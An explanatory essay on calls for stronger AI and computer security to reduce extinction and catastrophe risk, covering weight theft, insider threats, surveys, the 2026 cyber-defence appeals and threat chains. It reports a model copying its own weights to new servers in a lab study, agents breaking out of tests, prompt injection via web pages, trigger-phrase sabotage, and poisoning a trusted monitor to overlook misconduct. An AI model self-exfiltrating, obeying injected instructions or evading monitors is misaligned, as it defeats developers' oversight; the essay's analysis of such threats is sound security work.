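# Calls for digital and AI security to reduce the risk of extinction from advanced AI

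## What is to be secured, and against whom?

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, "security" can mean protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, keeping them from escaping their developers' control, or protecting other computers from attacks that AI makes easier. Researchers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and campaigners have called for much more of all three. Some of them argue that a stolen, sabotaged or escaped AI system could lead to human extinction. Others instead cite national security, or attacks on hospitals and water plants.

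The systems to be secured are mostly general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text and code, and they increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model is at least as capable as the best models that existed when it was made.

### Model weights

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by an adjustable strength, adds up the results and an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths and constants in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The final values of these numbers are the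 model weights, and what the model can do depends on them.

Finding good values for a model's weights is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Yet the finished weights can be stored in a file, and a trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

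Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, built their study of AI security around this file because it is the product of the computing power, data and research into better training methods that a rival would otherwise have to assemble. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the thief might infer from the file's structure. RAND's figures are old but show the difference in scale. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and a thousand make about 750 words). At that rate, the training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

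Getting enough chips to run a stolen model is still a hurdle. Two terabytes of weights do not fit in the memory of a single chip, so a thief needs a set of linked chips, and many such sets to run thousands of copies at once. Some proposals therefore add compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from actors who should not have them.

A developer that offers its model only over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines and can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who has the weights avoids these controls and can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a fair idea of the consequences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run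 it where no one is monitoring. Guarding copies of a published model would be pointless, so the argument about theft concerns only models whose weights are unpublished.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it. Weights are its most discussed target, but a competitor could gain a good deal without them. Algorithmic insights, the know-how for training models efficiently, are found in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's researchers thought a model's architecture much harder to protect than its weights, since many more employees need to know it and an engineer can memorise it. Distillation, which requires no break-in, means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot by itself surpass the most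 capable existing models, because it needs a stronger model to imitate, but it can spread abilities quickly, even from a model whose weights never leave the company.

### Two meanings of security

Calls for "AI security" often conflate two goals. One is to secure AI systems against theft, sabotage and escape, and the other is to secure everyone else's computers against attacks by people using AI or by AI systems acting on their own.

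Researchers who classify AI risks list these separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. The list, which appears on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has one entry for weaknesses in AI systems and their hardware that let an intruder in, and another for the use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons. Escape falls under neither entry, and the paper instead lists a system's ability to spread copies of itself under "dangerous capabilities", a heading that also covers harm without any human attacker.

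The two jobs also fall to different people. A small number of companies hold the weights of unpublished frontier models, and in principle they could protect those weights themselves. Protecting everything else falls to whoever runs an important computer, above all the operators of critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications. Success at one job does not guarantee success at the other. A company might guard its weights perfectly and still sell a service that helps a customer break into a bank, and a spy could still copy a model even if the power grid were perfectly secure.

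They do overlap at one point, in AI's ability to find flaws in software. The flaws most valuable to attackers are zero-days, which have no fix because the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know about them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders benefit too. Google's Big Sleep agent helps security researchers find zero-days before attackers use them. But if a company fails to protect a model that is good at finding flaws, a thief could use it to attack everyone else's computers.

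Under both meanings, engineers ask about three separate properties of a system.

*Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read something. AI companies have sometimes failed to maintain it. RAND's researchers count at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. They cite a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

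*Integrity* means that nobody has altered a system or its behaviour without permission. An attacker can violate it through prompt injection, such as by hiding instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page follows them and acts against its user. Sabotage means secretly altering the model itself, its training data or its infrastructure, for instance so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears.

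*Availability* means that a system works when people need it. Someone who disables the data centre behind a hospital's AI system destroys availability without reading or changing any data.

Measures that protect one security property can weaken another. Disconnecting the machines that hold a model's weights would be the surest way to keep the weights confidential, but customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour. RAND's researchers note that this limits how far a company can isolate the model. Their study covers only the confidentiality of weights, not integrity or availability, so it is not a plan for stopping sabotage.

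### Criminals, insiders, states and the AI itself

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For an introduction, it is enough to divide them by kind of adversary.

Criminals mostly want money. They might hold a company's data to ransom, sell a stolen model, or use AI to attack someone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

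Insider threat is the risk of theft, leaks or sabotage by employees, contractors and others with legitimate access. Locks and passwords do little to prevent it because insiders are already allowed past them, and a company cannot build models if it shuts out its own researchers.

States have the most money and patience, and they can combine attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting towards a protected asset. An intelligence service may try both bribing an employee and exploiting a software flaw against the same target. Discussions of commercial security often leave out high-priority state operations, but RAND's researchers include them because frontier models may become important to national security.

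The AI system itself is the unusual adversary on the list because it is also the asset being protected. It already runs inside the company's network, perhaps with permission to write and execute code there. It could be a threat without malice or consciousness if training has left it with a tendency to act in ways its developers did not intend, or if someone has directed it to do so. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. In at least one laboratory study, when a model had the opportunity, it copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. That conclusion rests on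 evidence up to December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Human extinction means that nobody is left alive, which is a far higher bar than most talk of catastrophe suggests. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He and two colleagues tried to describe ways AI might still cause extinction. They judged that firing every nuclear weapon would probably not be enough. A combination of engineered pathogens might be, if something also reached the communities that had isolated themselves. Secretly manufacturing several hundred megatons of extremely potent greenhouse gases might also be enough. Neither could happen by accident.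 Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

Loss of control is different from extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that people might never regain control of an AI system and still survive, perhaps in a world where they matter little. Many writers use "existential risk" for both extinction and permanent disempowerment, which makes their estimates hard to compare with estimates of extinction alone.

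The idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023 through a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The statement contained no probability estimate or proposed measures.

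Surveys supply probabilities, but of several different things. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of the question most closely related to extinction. Saeri and colleagues collected their survey responses in late 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents forecasts made by a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026.

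| Survey | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
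| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The last two rows provide almost no information about the risk of extinction, since a cyberattack on banks could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. The second row is more informative because it nearly sets an upper limit. Someone who puts a 2% probability on a tenth of humanity dying should put no more than 2% on extinction, unless they expect extinction to happen too gradually for a tenth to die within any five-year period.

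AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by the survey's organisers, reports that four different wordings of the 2023 question produced similar medians, one of 10% and the rest 5%. Answers also vary with who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a slightly altered version of the question was about 50%, most likely because people who attend such events are already worried.

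Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, considers it far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Hinton says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

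There is more agreement about smaller disasters, and digital security comes up most directly in discussions of them. When the panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explained what might kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, its members most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

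## Who has called for stronger security, and what do they ask for?

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were among the first to call for stronger computer security to prevent human extinction. Intelligence agencies, banks and AI companies called for it later, mostly for other reasons.

### Effective altruists on stolen AI

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted people concerned about global catastrophes to consider careers in information security. They expected states and others to attack leading AI projects. A theft might put the most powerful AI in malicious or careless hands, or rush everyone into using it before it was safe. They asked only for recruits, and thought there was work for roughly 3 to 15 such specialists at the time and probably for more than 25 within ten years. Open Philanthropy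 had been looking for one since February 2018 without success.

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim wrote *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) when Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and Heim worked on AI policy at the research centre GovAI. They thought the most likely cause of human extinction was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and they feared that reckless or hostile groups would steal what they needed to build it. They asked AGI developers, the suppliers of their chips and software, and researchers who advise on AI policy to take security seriously immediately, since spies might target any of them. They recommended starting with ordinary measures: up-to-date devices, encryption, a second proof of identity at login, and background checks. They thought keeping states out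 would take an "extraordinary" effort, but they prioritised awareness of the threat over any particular defence.

By February 2024 Ladish was running Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. RAND's researchers had proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by how capable an attacker it would probably stop. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk to effective altruists, Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they needed SL5, because the most capable states would make them a priority target. Reaching SL5 might take five years and about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not. He therefore asked for a partnership between industry and government.

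Ladish worried that someone could use a stolen model to make weapons, or that a thief in a hurry could run a very capable system without its developer's precautions. He thought running a system this way would probably raise existential risk a good deal once AGI existed. He suspected that states had already stolen weights, though from models too weak for the theft to be catastrophic.

In March 2024, Harris, Harris and Beall's *Defense in Depth* set out a plan for the American government to make advanced AI safer and more secure. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* reports that their four-person company, Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 200 people working in and around AI. According to WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*, *Defense in Depth* warned of an "extinction-level threat" in the worst case, and of foreign actors who might steal American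 AI and turn it into a weapon. Its proposals, as TIME summarised them, included tighter controls on AI chips and a possible ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. The State Department paid $250,000 for the work, but a notice at the front states that the views in it do not reflect those of the government.

Effective altruists have since narrowed their request. Chaver, in *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, writing from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), lists five neglected problems:

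- keeping weights and algorithms from thieves
- controlling who may use a model's dangerous abilities
- verifying what others do with their computing power
- getting useful work from AI systems that one does not trust
- preventing, finding and stopping AI systems that run without permission

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant advances on these problems with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. The post leaves critical infrastructure off the list because it already attracts money and attention. *AI security*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the work also matters for diplomacy, because countries will not trust a treaty to pause AI development if they cannot secure and inspect the machines it covers.

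### Rival states, terrorists and escaped systems

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different main reason in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He warned that China would steal American AI and catch up in the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every intellectual task. His second reason was safety, since he argued that American developers would have time to make their systems safe if they led by a year or two, but not if they led by only a month or two. He also feared that terrorists and small dictatorships would acquire AI-designed weapons.

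Aschenbrenner asked for far more than Ladish and Heim had. He wanted data centres, both for training models and for serving customers, to have no connection to outside networks and to be as physically secure as the best-protected military bases. Researchers would undergo intense vetting and work in rooms built for handling state secrets, and nobody could run code without someone else's approval. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, or a similar body would keep trying to break in. He thought none of this was possible without the government, which alone can threaten leakers with prison. He wanted to secure algorithmic insights first, because he believed that researchers were already making the discoveries behind AGI and that China would have key ones within 12 to 24 months.

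In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) shared much of this worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* but rejected the remedy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They saw three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They called security that could keep out a superpower "implausible". They wrote that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would send that talent abroad.

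They ask instead for protection against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who might publish a model because they believe it is right. Their suggestions range from closing the blinds during internal presentations to government help with vetting staff. They also want compute security and an international agreement that nobody will release the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. They think such a release could be far worse than theft by a superpower, because terrorists could also download the model.

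The SL5 Task Force, which also began in March 2025, assumes the opposite, that AI companies can prepare to keep out the most capable states. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people working quietly across several industries. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number at about 50, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers. The group wants American AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, but isn't asking them to adopt it immediately. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of the group's standard in March 2026 and aim to make such a switch possible by 2028 or 2029.

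The task force describes the harm differently in different places. Its mission page mentions "nation-state adversaries", national security and containment, but does not use the word "extinction". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2025* calls protecting weights and algorithms "an existential problem" and also mentions preventing loss of control. The Foresight Institute's speaker profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, connects security most closely to AI safety, saying that strong security would contain systems that might escape control and so give researchers time to learn how to make AI reliably do what its developers intend.

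In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for security as one part of a much larger demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and consider extinction the likely result if AI development continues as it is. They ask governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. Guarding model weights and algorithmic insights would help enforce the halt, as would controlling chips. They do not expect security to be enough by itself. They rate a national project in which the American government limited the spread of AI as having a low risk of misuse, but a high risk of loss of control and of war.

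### The appeals of 2026

Governments and large companies joined the calls for stronger security in 2026, after AI models became good at breaking into computers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced that April, could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, in The Spectator Australia's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), took this as a sign that AI systems themselves had become a threat, in addition to the people who use them. Most of the institutions that responded wrote about the threat from people using AI.

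OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026) sets out a plan to give more defenders access to AI. Akrites' open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* followed in June, backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others. Banks, telephone networks and utilities all rely on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The signatories warned that AI now finds flaws in this code faster than the volunteers and companies maintaining it can repair them, and announced a joint project to help.

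The best-known government appeal is *The AI shift in cyber risk*, published on 22 June 2026 by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It carries the names of six officials, one from each country's cyber security agency and a second American from the NSA. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

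Their audience is company boards and executives. They ask them to treat computer security as a business risk for which leaders are responsible, to give their security staff authority and money, and to make sure that defences would work during a real attack. Five practical actions follow:

1. Reduce the number of ways in, by limiting access and outside connections and by isolating systems that do not need to be reachable.
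2. Install security updates faster, since AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong proof of identity, and review permissions regularly.
5. Rehearse for a break-in on the assumption that one will happen, with the emphasis on fast containment and recovery.

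The officials also want products to be secure by design, with protections switched on by default, and they want organisations to use several layers of defence. They say defenders should use AI themselves to find flaws earlier and notice unusual behaviour. The agencies say the five actions "are not new" but have become more urgent.

OpenAI published the largest appeal, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (2026), on 27 August. It warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common and sophisticated "in the coming months", putting hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure at risk. IDM's *NAB Joins Global Cyber Defence Call* counted 127 signatories soon after publication, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and Visa. The number passed 200 within a week.

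The signatories agree on three principles. The first is that present security is inadequate after years of unrepaired flaws, excessive permissions and underfunded security teams. The second is that more defenders should have AI models that are good at security work. The third is that the response has to be worldwide because these abilities are spreading worldwide. The signatories then address four groups.

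The leaders of every organisation should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority, second only to critical business operations. Organisations should fix their most dangerous weaknesses, check that the fixes work, and demand better security in whatever they buy or build, including code written by AI. They should give each user and program only the access it needs. They can use cheaper AI models to search widely for flaws and keep frontier models for the hardest problems. Where a fix would interrupt an essential service, they should put another protection in place and test it.

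The letter asks security companies and their technology partners to test defences continuously against the abilities of frontier AI, and to help operators of critical infrastructure install AI-based defences. It also asks them to share information about threats and methods that have worked. It gives them three measures of progress: how many organisations have protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether repairs work.

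The signatories want governments to coordinate defence locally, nationally and internationally, and to fund it, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They also want governments to speed up "trusted access" programmes, which give vetted defenders access to AI models with strong hacking abilities. They say hospitals, water utilities and local authorities should get such tools along with practical help, and that governments should impose consequences on attackers.

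The signatories ask the frontier AI companies, several of which signed, to provide training, practical support, "significant funding" and access to models, above all for poorly resourced defenders of critical infrastructure. The companies should also build tools for monitoring AI systems and make it possible to trace what an AI agent does and who is accountable for it. When they find flaws in other people's software, they should disclose them privately and help verify the repairs. They should share their threat assessments with governments and maintainers of open-source software.

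### Which calls mention extinction?

Neither of the two large appeals of 2026 mentions extinction, loss of control or the theft of model weights. The table sorts the main calls by the harm each puts first, though several name more than one.

| Call | Main harm | In their words | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish and Heim, 2022 | Extinction | "human extinction" | AI developers, their suppliers, policy researchers |
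| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Extinction, in the worst case | "extinction-level threat" | The American government |
| Ladish, 2024 | Misuse and existential risk | "existential risk" | AI companies with government |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Extinction through loss of control | "human extinction" | Governments |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | A rival state's gain | "handing superintelligence to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) | AI companies and the American government |
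| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Rival states, terrorists, loss of control | "threats to national security" | Governments and AI companies |
| SL5 Task Force, from 2025 | Theft or takeover by a rival state | "nation-state adversaries" | AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers, government |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026 | Damage to organisations | "operational, financial and reputational exposure" | Boards and executives |
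| August letter, 2026 | Damage to critical infrastructure | "from hospitals to water treatment plants" | Every organisation |

The calls in the first four rows come from individuals and small organisations. Governments and large companies write about infrastructure and business. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but it proposed no measures. None of these documents is a call by the leading AI companies for stronger security to prevent extinction.

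The 2026 appeals don't mention extinction, but that is weak evidence of what the signatories believe. Officials writing to company boards have good reason to talk about money and operations, and a letter that needs more than a hundred signatures has to be acceptable to banks and telephone companies. The appeals are good evidence that security professionals expect more and faster attacks, but they don't support the further claim that such attacks, or a stolen model, could kill everyone.

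What writers ask for also depends on the harm they have in mind. Aschenbrenner wants fewer people to have access to the most capable models, while the August signatories want many more people to have access to capable models. They write that "no single company should control the future". A developer could try to satisfy both by guarding its weights while selling supervised access, but the August signatories don't specifically ask AI companies to protect their weights. At most, their general advice that every organisation raise its security standards covers this.

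### Criticism of the August letter

Critics objected less to the letter's warning than to how little it required of its signatories. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on the day of publication that the signatories had made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments. The letter states, in effect, that frontier AI companies "should" provide significant funding, but none of the companies names a sum or a date. In *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, a commentary for the trade publication CyberScoop, Rob Smith (2026) pointed out that without targets nobody could establish that the initiative had failed.

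Smith still thought the diagnosis was correct. He cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike for the first half of 2026. Of the attacks it observed on flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration of an attack, 88% came within 48 hours of the demonstration, faster than many organisations can approve a repair. He also saw a use for the three measures of progress. Security companies had publicly endorsed them, so customers could ask those companies how long they take to contain an attack, how many repairs fail when tested, and what the promised help would cost a rural hospital with 200 beds.

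Many of the letter's signatories, including CrowdStrike, sell security. In CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*, Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, said he would expect companies that believe in the emergency to put in substantial money of their own. He wanted public money to pay for basics, such as taking industrial controllers off the open internet, before it paid for AI defences. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, suggested that the signatories give away threat information and offer some services free to towns that cannot afford them.

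Jake Williams of IANS Research went further, suspecting the companies of wanting AI-powered break-ins to look inevitable when their own failures of containment were to blame. AI agents had broken out of their developers' tests in July, and *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) connects the letter to concern over those break-outs. Williams's suspicion is about the companies' motives, and a company can profit from a true warning. The Five Eyes agencies, which have no security products to sell, had given much the same warning two months earlier.

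The letter also has narrower support than its famous signatories suggest. According to a tally on the blog flyingpenguin, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that had not signed, although Nvidia had backed the open-source project in June. Because the letter contains no commitments, it barely constrains its signatories and does not constrain other developers at all.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, observed that the European Union was about to make much of what the letter requests compulsory. From 11 September, its Cyber Resilience Act would require vulnerabilities to be reported within 24 hours. But three member states were two years late in implementing a separate directive meant to coordinate governments and industry.

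## Why would better security make extinction less likely?

Better security can lower the risk of extinction only by breaking a chain of events that would otherwise kill everyone. Ladish and Heim described two such chains in 2022. They argued that if skilled hackers could not break into the organisations building AGI, those organisations would feel less pressure to hurry, and incautious groups would find AGI harder to build. Other writers have added theft for use in mass killing, sabotage, escape, attacks on infrastructure and the collapse of international agreements. The case for some of these chains is much weaker than for others.

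### Losing the time to be careful

The argument about lost time has five premises:

1. A fairly careful developer is ahead of less careful rivals.
2. A rival can steal the weights of its leading model, or the algorithmic insights behind it.
3. The rival can use what it stole to catch up.
4. Without the theft, the developer would have spent some of its lead on making its systems safe.
5. That work would have made an AI system less likely to kill everyone.

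Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, worries most about a theft just after a company has built a model that can do AI research by itself. He expects such models to design better models, which would design even better ones, in what he calls an intelligence explosion. A rival that had been far behind could use the stolen copy to start its own intelligence explosion. Both sides would then skip precautions, because a few months' lead in superintelligence might decide a war. A developer with a longer lead could instead spend, say, six extra months on safety research. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a close race of this kind is the greatest danger.

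*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a similar plot. State hackers give a copy of the newest American model to a Chinese company that is over six months behind, and the company prepares to release the model under its own name. The scenario illustrates the premises but is not evidence for them.

The third premise fails if the thief lacks chips. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), warns that someone with a model that automates AI research could quickly reach far more powerful systems, given "adequate computational resources". Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to build larger data centres than the United States, and he estimates that American algorithmic secrets could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power.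 Both are forecasts from 2024. If they are wrong, a theft might shorten, but not erase, the lead of a developer with more chips.

The fourth premise is more doubtful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that a company going at full speed puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety. If a company spent a year's lead in those proportions, it would mostly use the lead to get further ahead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* also assumes that a company 1 to 12 months ahead would tend to press on, accepting a large risk of AI takeover to improve its chance of winning. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* questions the value of reaching AGI first and then standing by while rivals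 catch up.

A lead at least gives a developer the choice of slowing down. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares several situations. In the best, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and he puts the risk of AI takeover at 7%. In between, the American government secures a lead of one to three years, or a company acting alone uses a lead of two to nine months. In the worst, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%. These situations differ in political will as well as time, so the gap between 7% and 75% does not show how much a longer lead alone would reduce the risk.

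Whether extra time lowers the risk depends on the source of the danger, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two. "State hazard" comes from keeping a model in use at its current level of capability, and it accumulates every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take. If *H* is the total hazard over a period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

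The paper cites a worked example in which the chance of irreversibly losing control is 75% when development runs at full speed, which makes *H* about 1.39. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the length of full-speed development as 18 months. A developer might use its lead to extend this to 24 months. If all the danger were state hazard and the extra research produced nothing useful, *H* would grow by a third and the risk would rise to 84%. If all the danger were step hazard and the research halved it, the risk would fall to 50%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so the fifth premise is a reasonable but unquantified hope.

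### Mass killing with a stolen model

Someone who stole an AI model could use it as a weapon. For this to cause extinction, the thief would have to remove the model's safeguards, want to kill on an enormous scale, and have a laboratory or some other means of doing it. The model would also have to supply a skill that the thief lacked.

Thieves could easily remove a stolen model's safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish reports that his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that thieves would also be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to be careful. A shortage of chips would matter less for making a pathogen, which one copy of a model could advise on, than for automating AI research, which might take thousands of copies.

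Motive is a bigger obstacle, because states are the most likely to succeed in stealing a frontier model, and their leaders would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Anyone who does want humanity dead probably lacks a state's hacking ability. But the first thief could sell a stolen copy, publish it or lose it to another thief. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that when developers release weights, the risks spread across borders permanently, and the same would be true if someone posted stolen weights online.

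This chain leads much more easily to catastrophe than to extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the spread of AI with a hacker's or a virologist's skills would lower the barriers to "catastrophe", which is easier to defend than a claim about extinction. As Vermeer pointed out, killing most people would still fall far short of killing everyone. Google DeepMind also recommends less protection against this danger, with security level 2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction and the stricter level 4 for one that automates AI research.

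### Careless owners

A thief who wants only profit or military strength could still cause extinction by losing control of the stolen system. Ladish thinks that thieves would be worse than average at keeping control. Most plans for handling powerful AI require a patient developer, and someone under enough pressure to steal a model would probably feel pressure to use it quickly. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short brief inviting people to work on the problem, describes a scenario in which a well-resourced state or company steals a model that can improve itself, runs it without proper controls, and loses control of the resulting superintelligence.

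Powerful AI can end up with careless owners even if nobody steals it. According to *Ten people on the inside*, if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, some will very probably neglect the risk. Security would then reduce the number of careless owners, but not to zero.

Most writers expect the thief to be the Chinese state, and the evidence on whether it would be careless is mixed. In November 2026, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Later that month, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, also thinks it is getting harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor issue. But the *Qiushi* article did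 not call for slower development, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

If China's leaders take the danger seriously, the case for preventing theft is weaker. It still holds in part, because even a cautious thief would get the weights without the people who trained and tested the model, and so would know less about how it misbehaves.

### Sabotage

An attacker could secretly change how a model behaves without stealing its weights. This could lead to disaster only if the developer's tests missed the change and people then trusted the model with enough power to do great harm.

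The attacker could also go after the safeguards. Developers can supervise a powerful system that may be untrustworthy by having a weaker, trusted AI check its work. Someone who corrupted the weaker model's training data could make it overlook certain kinds of misconduct. This might take only some poisoned examples, which could enter with the large amounts of outside data that developers already bring in, whereas a thief has to move terabytes out of the company's network. A company that prevents theft could therefore still be open to sabotage.

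A state has no obvious reason to make a rival's model kill everyone, including the state's own citizens. It would more likely want the model to leak secrets or write faulty code for the rival's army. The more plausible danger is that a saboteur disables some monitoring for a limited purpose and accidentally frees a system that already had dangerous aims. Such sabotage would do much less harm if the developer had made the system safe.

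### Escape

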